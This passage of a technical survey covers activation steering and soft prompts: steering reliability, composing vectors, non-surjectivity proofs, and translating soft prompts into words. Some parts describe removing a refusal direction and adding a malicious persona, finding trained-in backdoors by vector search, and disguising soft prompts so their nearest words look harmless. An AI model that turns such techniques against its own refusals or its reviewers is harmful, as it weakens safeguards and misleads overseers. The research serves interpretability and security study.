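On average, steering raised $m$, but on about a third of all questions it lowered $m$, making the desired answer less likely. The share of such reversals ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, where a developer could have predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. Some vectors therefore easily pass the first working test for a control language, a reliable effect, while others made by the same method in the same model fail it.

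More examples would probably not have helped, since the reversals remained even though the vectors had stabilized. Braun and colleagues report that vectors made from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.)

The problem seems to be that the average can hide how much the pairs differ from one another. If the activations for each pair of texts differ by $(2,0)$, the steering vector is $v = (2,0)$, and adding it to a new activation imitates a change that occurs in the model. But the average is also $(2,0)$ if half of the pairs differ by $(2,6)$ and the other half by $(2,-6)$. Each difference is then more than 70 degrees away from $v$, and adding $v$ imitates none of them. Braun and colleagues found that steering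 vectors had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences agreed more closely with the vector's direction.

A related measure is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the line through their average activations. To calculate it, one projects all the activations onto this line and divides the distance between the two averages by the spread of the examples. Datasets with high separation were easier to steer. A developer can calculate both measures from the training activations alone, before steering anything.

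These numbers come from multiple-choice questions given to one small, fairly old model, and a fall in $m$ does not always change the model's answer. Braun (2025) develops the same results in a master's thesis made available in 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that a constant shift is too simple to approximate behaviors that a model represents nonlinearly. The thesis uses the same model and 36 datasets, so it offers an explanation for the results but does not independently confirm them.

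### Where the activations come from

How activations are collected can matter as much as the mean-difference formula applied to them. To make a vector for answers full of emoji, for example, one could record activations from prompts that request emoji or from answers that contain them, and either read only the last token or average over all tokens. Ye and colleagues compared these options in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 20 target behaviors that included mentioning coffee, sounding angry and giving nonsensical answers. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it as showing the behavior and still being normal, readable text. The average success rates were as follows.

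| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The weakest steering vectors came from texts that contained only answers showing the behavior, such as emoji-filled answers, even though these texts showed it most plainly. The best vectors came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior, before the model had written any answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that one capturing what it has already written is much less useful.

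The researchers tested this explanation on 16 tasks in which the two are easier to separate, such as giving the opposite of a word. With the prompt "big", the model has to work out "small" just before writing it and has nothing left to work out afterward. Activations from just before the answer gave far better vectors than activations averaged over a text that already contained it. In an answer about coffee or one full of emoji, by contrast, the model keeps preparing the next instance of the behavior as it writes, which may be why vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer did fairly well in the table. When the researchers removed the component along the "about to do it" direction from those vectors, success fell from 0.527 to 0.334 in the Qwen model and from 0.521 to 0.305 in Google's Gemma.

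Activations from just before an answer also contain much that is unrelated to the target. If a series of remarks about dogs breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", the last activation reflects the dogs, but also the grammar and topic of the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the unfinished exchange again without the earlier remarks and subtracted the resulting activation. With mean-based vectors, subtracting this activation instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen.

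All these scores are the best the researchers found across a range of layers and strengths, so a user with one fixed setting should expect lower scores. The last prompt token still outperformed averaged answers when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

Braun and colleagues had reached a different result on a similar point when they compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with the answer included and some without. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none clearly worked better than the others. Different measures of success may explain part of the disagreement. Shifting the scores of two given answers is easier than making a model bring up coffee unprompted in a readable paragraph, so a mediocre vector might manage only the first. Nobody seems to have run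 both tests on the same vectors.

Davarmanesh and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on a larger set of targets. Their benchmark has 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and areas of expertise. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers varied only which of these tokens they took the activations from. Using the token that opens the label for the turn, they could steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards about 75% of the fears. Using the token that closes the label, two tokens later, they could steer it towards only about 10%. For moods, the closing token worked better, with 99% compared with 73% for the opening token.

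No single token was best for everything, so at each layer they used the token that attended most to the instruction. This raised the share of concepts they could steer from 49% to 78%. They then labeled each training example by how much its token attended to the instruction, instead of treating all positive examples alike. Together with a better choice of layers, this raised the share to about 95%.

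The earlier method in this comparison came from a team that also included Radhakrishnan, and MIT News reported in February 2026 that the team's work had appeared in *Science*. A refinement nearly doubled the method's success rate, so a failed steering vector is poor evidence that a model cannot be steered towards a concept. The 95% figure is compatible with the reversals that Braun and colleagues found, because it is a percentage of concepts, and a concept can count as steerable even if its vector fails on some questions.

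### Adding several vectors

A set of vectors would be more like a language if people could combine them freely. The simplest way is to add several at once:

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \cdots$$

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, describe two reasons why the vectors may interfere. The vectors differ in length, and their directions can be partly aligned or opposed. At layer 7 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the longest of several trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate a plain sum. Scaling all the vectors to length one fixes the first problem but not the second. The vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone had one of 0.46.

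The effect of direction follows from a short calculation. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length one and cosine similarity $\rho$. The part of their sum that points along $u_1$ is

$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = 1 + \rho.$$

Adding the expert vector to the concise one therefore cuts the push towards conciseness from 1 to 0.55. Adding the empathetic vector to the casual one raises the push towards a casual tone to 1.46, which may be too strong. Each vector keeps exactly the push it had alone only if the vectors are at right angles. With many vectors, a developer would have to readjust every strength whenever one changed.

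Early attempts to merge several vectors into one had little success, so Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They combined a format vector with a length vector in Phi-3, and a lowercase vector with one that excluded a word. The model met both requirements in each pair more often than it did without steering. Kang and colleagues confirmed the approach on larger models. Their language and conciseness vectors worked together when each was added at its own best layer, but adding a third kind of vector was only partly successful. Combinations also became less reliable as the vectors' directions grew more alike, as happened with language and conciseness at later layers.

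Kang and colleagues scored each combination with the harmonic mean, which is low when any one score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. A combination can count as successful even when the writing is flawed. One success they print is an answer to a question about how vaccination and herd immunity work. The answer is short and in German, as intended, but it contains grammatical mistakes and leaves out herd immunity.

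Steering vectors that are at right angles when added to a model can still interfere with each other in later layers, because those layers are not linear. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) addresses this with gates, small trained components that set how strongly each vector is applied. A gate trained alone is trained only on activations that no other vector has altered, so the method trains the gates for a given combination together, with all the vectors switched on. Ghasemi and colleagues avoid training by rotating the activation within the space that the vectors span, which keeps its length constant. They report stronger and more balanced control than with plain addition.

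Both remedies are signs that steering vectors do not yet combine the way words do. A speaker can put "short" and "German" into one sentence without checking how the two interact. Some pairs of steering vectors can also be combined this freely, but so far the only way to find out which ones is to test them on the particular model.

### Vectors found without a named concept

All the vectors so far began with words, since somebody named a behavior and wrote texts that did or did not show it. Mack and Turner looked for vectors without naming anything. They add a vector of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Slightly simplified, the aim is

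$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R}\; \sum_{t} \lVert h_t^{\mathrm{late}}(v) - h_t^{\mathrm{late}}(0) \rVert,$$

where $h_t^{\mathrm{late}}(v)$ is the activation at position $t$ of the later layer when the vector is present. Nothing in this formula refers to a behavior, and a single prompt is enough for training. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the previous ones.

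For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a vector length $R$ large enough to clearly change the model's text but small enough to keep it fluent. Random vectors of the same length mostly led the model to rephrase its usual answer, if they changed it at all. The trained vectors therefore work because of their direction, which later layers respond to unusually strongly.

Mack and Turner trained vectors on one arithmetic problem, using a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. One vector caused the model to write out its reasoning before answering and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The vector evidently elicited a skill that the model already had, as prefixes often do. The search also uncovered simple backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that the researchers had trained into the same model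 and that normally appear only after a trigger. It found these from a prompt without the trigger but missed more subtle backdoors.

When a search for steering vectors has no target, someone has to read the steered text to work out what each vector does. Most of the evidence in the post is qualitative in this way, and many vectors do very little. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single prompt in a 14-billion-parameter model, and most only reworded the answer the model would have given anyway.

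## Can a text prompt produce what steering produces?

When a steering vector outperforms a prompt, the prompt may just be poor, and nobody can try every possible text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) avoids the search by treating the question mathematically. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of the space it maps into, and the paper examines whether the function from prompts to activations reaches the activations that steering produces. An activation is prompt-reachable if some text prompt produces it in the unmodified model. The paper proves that steered activations are almost surely (with probability one) not prompt-reachable. The theorems concern internal states, though, and a prompt might lead to the same behavior through a different state.

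### Why different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), which shows that two different text prompts almost surely give different activations at their last tokens, a property called injectivity. This is surprising because several operations inside a model, such as normalization, discard information.

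Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last activation that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from $s$. The squared distance between the two activations is a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

If the model's components are smooth enough, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The sine function, for instance, is zero only at isolated points, which a number drawn at random from an interval almost surely misses. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and the researchers construct one by hand. If the prompts first differ at the third token, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the third, which carries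 the difference to the last position. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out the possibility that training moves the weights to a point where two prompts collide. They show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it to zero volume. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, step sizes below one and a finite number of steps. It doesn't cover models deliberately altered to cause collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

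The researchers then compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in several models and found no matches. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. In the first layer, the smallest distance was 0.001, still a thousand times their threshold for a match. Injectivity means that, in exact arithmetic, the last activation loses no information about the prompt.

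Their algorithm SipIt uses this property to recover a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens one at a time until the activation matches. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for the next position. Each position takes at most one trial per token in the vocabulary, and gradients help to pick likely candidates first. In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour.

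### Why steering leaves the set of prompt-reachable states

The states that prompts can produce at any layer are therefore finitely many points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between these points "holes" and prove that steering with three kinds of vector produces states in these holes.

Adding a vector $v$ with strength 1 to the activation $r$ of one prompt gives the activation $r'$ of another only if $v$ equals $r' - r$ exactly. There are only finitely many such differences, so a random vector drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely equals none of them.

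A mean-difference vector is harder to deal with, because it comes from the model's own activations and might happen to be one of these differences. With a single pair of prompts it certainly is. If $v = h(a) - h(b)$, adding it to the last activation of prompt $b$ gives

$$h(b) + h(a) - h(b) = h(a),$$

which prompt $a$ produces without any steering. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two texts in the positive set and two in the negative set. The steering vector then depends on the weights in the same smooth way as the activations do, and they can repeat the argument about real-analytic functions. They construct weights for which the steered activation differs from the activation of a given other prompt, and conclude that the two almost never coincide.

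They also assume that the texts differ in length and that no position holds the same token in every text of a set. They say that all practical datasets meet these conditions, but chat models wrap every prompt in the same formatting tokens, so the texts usually begin and end with the same tokens. This gap is probably fixable. For example, if both sets end in the same token, the weights they construct for prompts with different last tokens still keep the two activations distinct.

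The third theorem deals with a vector chosen to produce a match. If the steering vector is the difference between two prompts' activations at one position, adding it to the first prompt's activations there reproduces the second's exactly. But steering adds the same vector at the next position, where the difference between the prompts is almost surely not the same. If the difference is $(2,1)$ at the first position and $(2,1.3)$ at the second, steering misses by $(0,0.3)$ at the second. Matching a whole text would require the difference to be the same at every position. The argument applies only to a constant vector, because steering with a different vector at each position could copy any prompt's activations exactly.

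### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the theory on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering vectors from earlier work, subtracting one that controls whether a model declines a request and adding a persona vector for a malicious character. They tried ten prompts with each vector.

SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models. It failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one. When the researchers made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, with an occasional wrong token. The model answered the reconstructed prompt as it would without steering. Even strong steering did not bring the activations close to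 those of other tokens, so steering evidently does not work by making one token look like another.

However, the failure at the first token is weak evidence. That position has only as many natural activations as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and no single token is likely to mean "answer the following question maliciously". SipIt also considers only prompts of the same length as the original, but a person trying to imitate steering with text would put instructions or examples before the question.

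A second test therefore placed up to 64 demonstrations before the question, each pairing another request with the steered model's answer to it. The researchers then compared the activations at the question and its answer with those that steering had produced there. With 32 or 64 demonstrations, the Llama model began to behave as it did under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no demonstrations, and the distance grew as the researchers added more. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance grew only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and steering produce similar behavior in different ways.

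Distance is a crude measure for this purpose. Suppose a natural activation is $(1,1)$ and steering moves it to $(3,1)$, a distance of 2. If demonstrations instead move the natural activation to $(3,5)$, its distance from the steered one doubles to 4, even though the first coordinate, the only one steering changed, now matches. Sixty-four demonstrations add new topics and a long conversation, which can move the activations in directions unrelated to the behavior.

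The researchers also tried an automatic prompt optimizer and prefixes of up to 15 learned vectors, but found no match. They say that such searches cannot rule out a matching prompt, so the claim that none exists must rest on the theorems.

### How much the theorems prove

By the injectivity theorem, no two prompts produce the same activation. Even correcting a typo or paraphrasing faithfully changes it. If exact equality is the standard, no prompt can do what another prompt does. No prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation either, so this failure alone does not set steering apart from prompting.

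A stronger result would show that no prompt comes near a steered activation. The existing proofs do not imply this, because every point in a region can be close to some member of a finite set. For example, only 1,001 numbers from 0 to 1 have at most three decimals. A random number in that range is almost surely not one of them, but it is always within 0.0005 of one. Something similar is conceivable for prompts because there are so many of them. A grid with ten levels for each of 4,096 coordinates has $10^{4{,}096}$ points, about as many as there are texts of 800 tokens. However, the activations of those texts probably do not spread out evenly. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

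The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers, but software rounds them, so only finitely many are possible. If an activation consists of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, texts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible activations. Some of these texts must then share an activation, and counting alone no longer shows that most states are out of reach. Such collisions seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits. Mishra and colleagues got much the same results from a 4-bit version of the Llama model as from the original, though they acknowledge that their theorems do not cover rounding.

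Steering a model into harmful behavior doesn't by itself show that a user could get the same behavior with a prompt, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. Mishra and colleagues point out that steering may work through a state that no prompt reaches, so whether a prompt can produce the behavior has to be tested separately. The theorems don't rule out such a prompt.

### Making a vector act like a prompt

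Other researchers study how well a vector can imitate a prompt. Zhu and Zhu prove that, at a single attention head, changing the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

Let the last token of the prompt have the exponentiated attention score $e_n$ and the value $v_n$, and let an added token have $e_p$ and $v_p$. The scores of all other tokens add up to $E$, and their values, each multiplied by its score, add up to $S$. With the added token, the head's output is

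$$\frac{S + e_n v_n + e_p v_p}{E + e_n + e_p}.$$

Steering can give the same output without the added token if it turns the last token into a stand-in for both, with the score and value

$$e' = e_n + e_p, \qquad v' = \frac{e_n v_n + e_p v_p}{e_n + e_p}.$$

Suppose $e_n = 2$, $e_p = 3$ and $E = 5$. In the longer prompt, the last token gets 20% of the attention and the added token gets 30%. In the steered version, the last token has a score of 5 and gets 50%, and its value is $0.4\,v_n + 0.6\,v_p$. It therefore contributes $0.2\,v_n + 0.3\,v_p$, the same as the two tokens together in the longer prompt.

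A single steering vector can set both a token's value and its attention score because an activation has many more coordinates than the value that one head computes from it. Some directions therefore change the token's key without changing its value. One part of the vector sets the value, and another part, along one of these directions, corrects the score. The theorem requires only that at least one of these directions affects the score for the current query.

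The match holds for one head and one query, with all other activations held fixed. When the model moves to a new position, the query changes and the same vector may no longer fit. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error grew with this distance. It also tended to grow when the researchers added more prompt tokens or steered more positions, so a vector should imitate one word more easily than a paragraph. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely. Their theorem shows that every added token that meets its conditions has a matching vector, but not that every vector has a matching token.

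Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, apply the same idea to whole models. They run a model twice on the same answer, once with an instruction, such as a request to flatter the user, and once without it. They then subtract the activations at each token to measure the instruction's effect there. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect was strong at some tokens, such as sentence markers and points where the answer could become more or less flattering, and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering reproduces this pattern poorly because it adds the same vector at every token.

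They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b).$$

The direction $z$ is the same for every token, and $w$ and $b$ determine the steering strength for each token. Training adjusts all three to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The most faithful version does this at every layer.

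To judge how close the copy was, Heyman and Vandeputte took several instructions that asked for flattery in different words and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. From layer 10 of the Llama model onward, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than the activations from equivalent prompts were to each other. This steering doesn't reproduce the prompted activations exactly, but the difference is within the range of ordinary paraphrase. The same comparison could make the open question about near matches more definite, by testing whether any prompt comes as close to a given steered activation as one paraphrase comes to another.

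The table compares this imitation with ordinary steering and with prompting. For the persona traits (malice, flattery and making things up), a judge model rated how strongly the answers showed the trait. The steering strength was set so that the text was as coherent as under prompting. For the format instructions, the scores are the percentages of answers that followed the instruction.

| Task and model | Mean-difference steering | Imitation of prompting | Prompting |
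|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Persona traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Persona traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| Format instructions, Phi-3-mini | 29.0 | 48.8 | 72.5 |
| Format instructions, Gemma-2-2B | 39.1 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| Format instructions, Mistral-7B | 19.8 | 54.1 | 61.8 |
| Format instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 71.3 | 85.7 |

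On persona traits, the imitation slightly outperformed the prompts it had learned from, probably in part because the researchers trained it only on answers in which prompting had succeeded. It also beat prompting on AxBench, where prompting had originally outperformed every activation steering method tested. On format instructions, it did worse than prompting in all four models. For some of these instructions, training hardly brought the activations closer to those that prompting produces, which suggests that steering along a single direction cannot represent them. Others need a detail that one vector cannot supply, such as how many sections an answer should have.

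When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the steering to produce the right text and ignored the activations, it was a less faithful copy but controlled behavior better. Format scores rose to between 61% and 72%, beating prompting in one of the four models. Without the instructions that need such details, this version beat prompting in three.

### Steering a single token

Prompting and steering also differ in timing. A prompt comes before the model starts to write, whereas most steering methods add a vector at every new token. To test whether this repetition is necessary, Zhu and Zhu added a steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or only at that token and the next four. They tested four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks: refusing unsafe requests, controlling sentiment, being polite, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

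Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and reduced the model's accuracy less. It even influenced the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

Steering one position more strongly can partly replace steering several positions weakly. If the attention weights stay the same, the strength needed is the original strength multiplied by the total attention on all the steered positions and divided by the attention on the one that remains. With weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a strength of 0.1, steering only the third position requires a strength of $0.1 \times 4/2 = 0.2$. Among the strengths tested at a single attention head, the calculated strength matched full steering most closely. To control behavior, the researchers still chose the strength by trial, because a close match to full steering may also reproduce its damage to accuracy.

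After steering stops, its effect can persist in two ways. The altered position leaves altered keys and values in the cache, and the words the model has already written become part of the context. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of a refusal followed. If the written words account for most of the persisting effect, a text prompt that produces the same opening should produce much the same continuation. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

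### Prompts as evidence, steering as a prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) try to predict how prompting and steering together change a model's answers, whereas the findings so far compare activations or how well two methods reach a goal. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make a statement, for example one typical of a narcissist, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied $N$, the number of earlier questions in the prompt with answers that fit the character (up to 128), and $m$, the strength of a mean-difference steering vector.

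Let $o$ be the odds of an answer that fits the character, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the other answer. Their formula is

$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

In this formula, $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence from the examples accumulates, with each new example counting for less than the one before. Here $\alpha$ is not a steering strength. The researchers interpret the formula as a Bayesian update of the model's belief about which character it should play. The examples are evidence, and steering changes the character's prior probability.

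With invented numbers, let $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without examples or steering, the probability of an answer in character is about 2%. It reaches 50% when $0.5\sqrt{N} = 4$, which takes 64 examples. With one unit of steering, the examples only have to contribute 2, which takes 16 examples, 48 fewer than without steering.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.98 across five sets of character questions. They also predicted how many examples would make the model more likely than not to answer in character, with a correlation of 0.97. Because the effects of examples and steering add together, some number of examples can replace a given amount of steering. For this kind of question, the formula's accuracy is the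 most direct evidence that text can produce what steering produces.

The evidence is limited to concepts with two alternatives and one way of making steering vectors. The formula breaks down at large steering strengths, and in one small Microsoft model steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many questions and gives every question the same shift $a\,m$, whereas Braun and colleagues found that steering lowered the desired answer's score on about a third of individual questions. Even a correct prediction of "Yes" or "No" is weak evidence that two longer answers would resemble each other.

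Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent, because steering can put a model into states that no set of examples produces. This objection is compatible with the formula, which predicts the probabilities of answers, not whole activations. Two prompts, or a prompt and a vector, can produce the same probabilities through different activations.

### Reaching a state and reaching a behavior

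Many internal states lead to the same text. The softmax uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 6 for "Yes" and 4 for "No" give the same probabilities as scores of 3 and 1. If the software always picks the most probable token, scores of 6 and 5 also produce "Yes". Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer into a prompt and told the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to copy it. The model repeated the answer word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones.

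A prompt can produce any single answer by asking the model to copy it, at least if the model follows the instruction. A steering vector is interesting because it changes the answers to many questions without anyone preparing those answers in advance. Showing that text cannot do the same would require a vector whose effect across many inputs no prompt reproduces. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, steering worked better than their prompts for refusing unsafe requests and for giving the final answer in plain text. They suggest that prompting may be weak at producing plain-text answers because the models tend to put mathematical answers in a box. Both results could be examples of such an effect, but a better prompt might work as well as steering, and the theorems about activations do not establish whether one exists.

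For someone who wants polite or concise answers, only the behavior matters, so a prompt that produces it through a different internal state works just as well. The state matters to researchers who steer a model to learn how it works. Mishra and colleagues warn that if no prompt can produce the steered state, what the model does in that state may not be something it does in ordinary use.

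## Can soft prompts and steering vectors be put into words?

Translating a soft prompt or steering vector into words would give people a candidate text prompt and let them check what the vector does before using it. The simplest way to try this is to look up which words the vector most resembles.

### Nearest-word decoding

Software can compare each vector in a soft prompt with every row of the embedding table. Nearest-word decoding replaces the vector $s_i$ with the token whose embedding $e_w$ has the largest dot product with it:

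$$w_i = \arg\max_{w}\; s_i \cdot e_w.$$

The tokens closest to a soft prompt are usually gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a soft prompt that makes a model answer concisely. Its closest tokens are "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that have nothing to do with length. All four have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so none is a good match.

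Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that nearest-word decoding can also produce a clear text that is wrong. They trained soft prompts to perform a task while staying close to the embeddings of a text $w_1,\dots,w_L$ that they had chosen in advance:

$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_L}\; \ell(s_1,\dots,s_L) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert s_i - e_{w_i}\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the task, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second term pulls the soft prompt towards the text. The researchers used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. None of their 62 texts described the task the soft prompt was trained for. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the second term. The table gives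 average accuracy in percent and how much the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text (100 is a perfect match).

| Task | Accuracy, free soft prompt | Accuracy, tied to an unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
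| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Making a soft prompt decode as a chosen, unrelated text lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. An overlap of 94 or more generally means that only one word differs from the chosen text. A soft prompt that correctly labels film reviews can therefore decode as an instruction to write a question, or even to reverse a review's sentiment.

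Khashabi and colleagues explain that this happens because the loss has many local minima, and some very good ones lie close to the embeddings of almost any text. Nearest-word decoding cannot distinguish these solutions because it reduces each vector to one token, but the model can respond to small differences across all the coordinates. Disguises worked better in larger models and with longer prompts. With prompts of only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%.

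These soft prompts were built to mislead, and their training started from the embeddings of the chosen text, which made it easier for them to stay close to that text. The experiment shows that misleading soft prompts exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce one. The result matters most for security, because an attacker could distribute a harmful soft prompt whose nearest words look harmless.

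### Descriptions from the model

A soft prompt affects a model through the activations that the model computes from it, so these activations may be easier to interpret than the prompt's vectors. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that uses these activations to describe the prompt in words. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and stores the activations at the prompt's $n$ positions in one layer. It then runs the same model on a list of classification tasks, each with a short description and its labels. The list ends with $n$ placeholder tokens, and InSPEcT replaces their activations with the stored ones. If the model has processed the soft prompt as a description of a task, it should continue the list with that description.

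The researchers tried this on Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four of the five tasks from *Prompt Waywardness*. They left out the fifth because its soft prompts performed poorly. The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference descriptions. One soft prompt for film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions.

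The list never included the task in question, so the correct labels had to come from the stored activations. But training a soft prompt to elicit "positive" or "negative" could make those words more likely anywhere, including in a list of tasks. A word such as "sentiment" is better evidence that the model decoded an instruction, because the soft prompt was not trained to elicit it.

InSPEcT can also expose shortcuts that soft prompts learn. In one dataset, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, certain words occur more often with certain labels. When Ramati and colleagues used InSPEcT to ask which features a soft prompt relied on, the resulting descriptions began to include such words early in training. Soft prompts whose descriptions contained one of these words tended to overpredict the associated label, while those whose descriptions contained none showed no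 such bias on average.

However, a description that identifies the task may not work as a replacement for the soft prompt. Ramati and colleagues say that a description may fail to make the model output the labels that the soft prompt elicits.

Neologism learning, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes a test of whether a learned embedding can be put into words. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes the method as adding one new token to the vocabulary and training its embedding on examples of a behavior. Because the new token can appear in ordinary sentences, researchers can ask the model what it means. They then put the model's answer into a text prompt in place of the token and check whether it produces the behavior, which is a more demanding test than word overlap.

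### Soft prompts trained inside a sentence

The blog post builds on this idea by giving soft prompts a grammatical role. Its results are preliminary because they come from one researcher's work on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. The researcher first trained four vectors to reproduce the effect of including the instruction "Be concise" in the prompt, adjusting them until the model's next-token probabilities resembled those the instruction produces. The researcher measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

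One soft prompt came before the user's message, as usual. The other filled the blank in a frame such as "Be ___", "Act ___" or "Please ___". The frame changed from step to step, so the vectors had to work in every frame. The researcher then asked the model what the instruction meant. The table shows one of the model's several answers in each case.

| Target | Position of the soft prompt | Share of the gap closed | One of the model's descriptions |
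|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | Before the message | 97% | "Rewrite." |
| "Be concise." | In a frame | 99% | "Be concise." |
| Steered literary style | Before the message | 76% | "Re-write." |
| Steered literary style | In a frame | 66% | "Emulate J.G. Ballard." |

All the listed descriptions of the framed conciseness prompt were correct. The top description of the prepended one mentioned conciseness but wrongly presented it as a request to summarize the instruction, and the others missed it. When the target behavior was answering in Spanish, the prepended soft prompt made the model write its description in Spanish without saying that this was the instruction. With the framed version, the model wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

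The two conciseness prompts had nearly the same effect, but the model could describe only one of them. Whether a model can describe a vector therefore depends on more than the behavior it produces. According to the post, the difference arises because a frame keeps activations close to those of ordinary text. To test this explanation, the researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The written instruction activated 532 features in a middle layer. The prepended soft prompt shared 5 of these features, and the framed one shared 36, including some for brevity. The larger overlap supports the explanation, although 36 is only 7% of the instruction's features.

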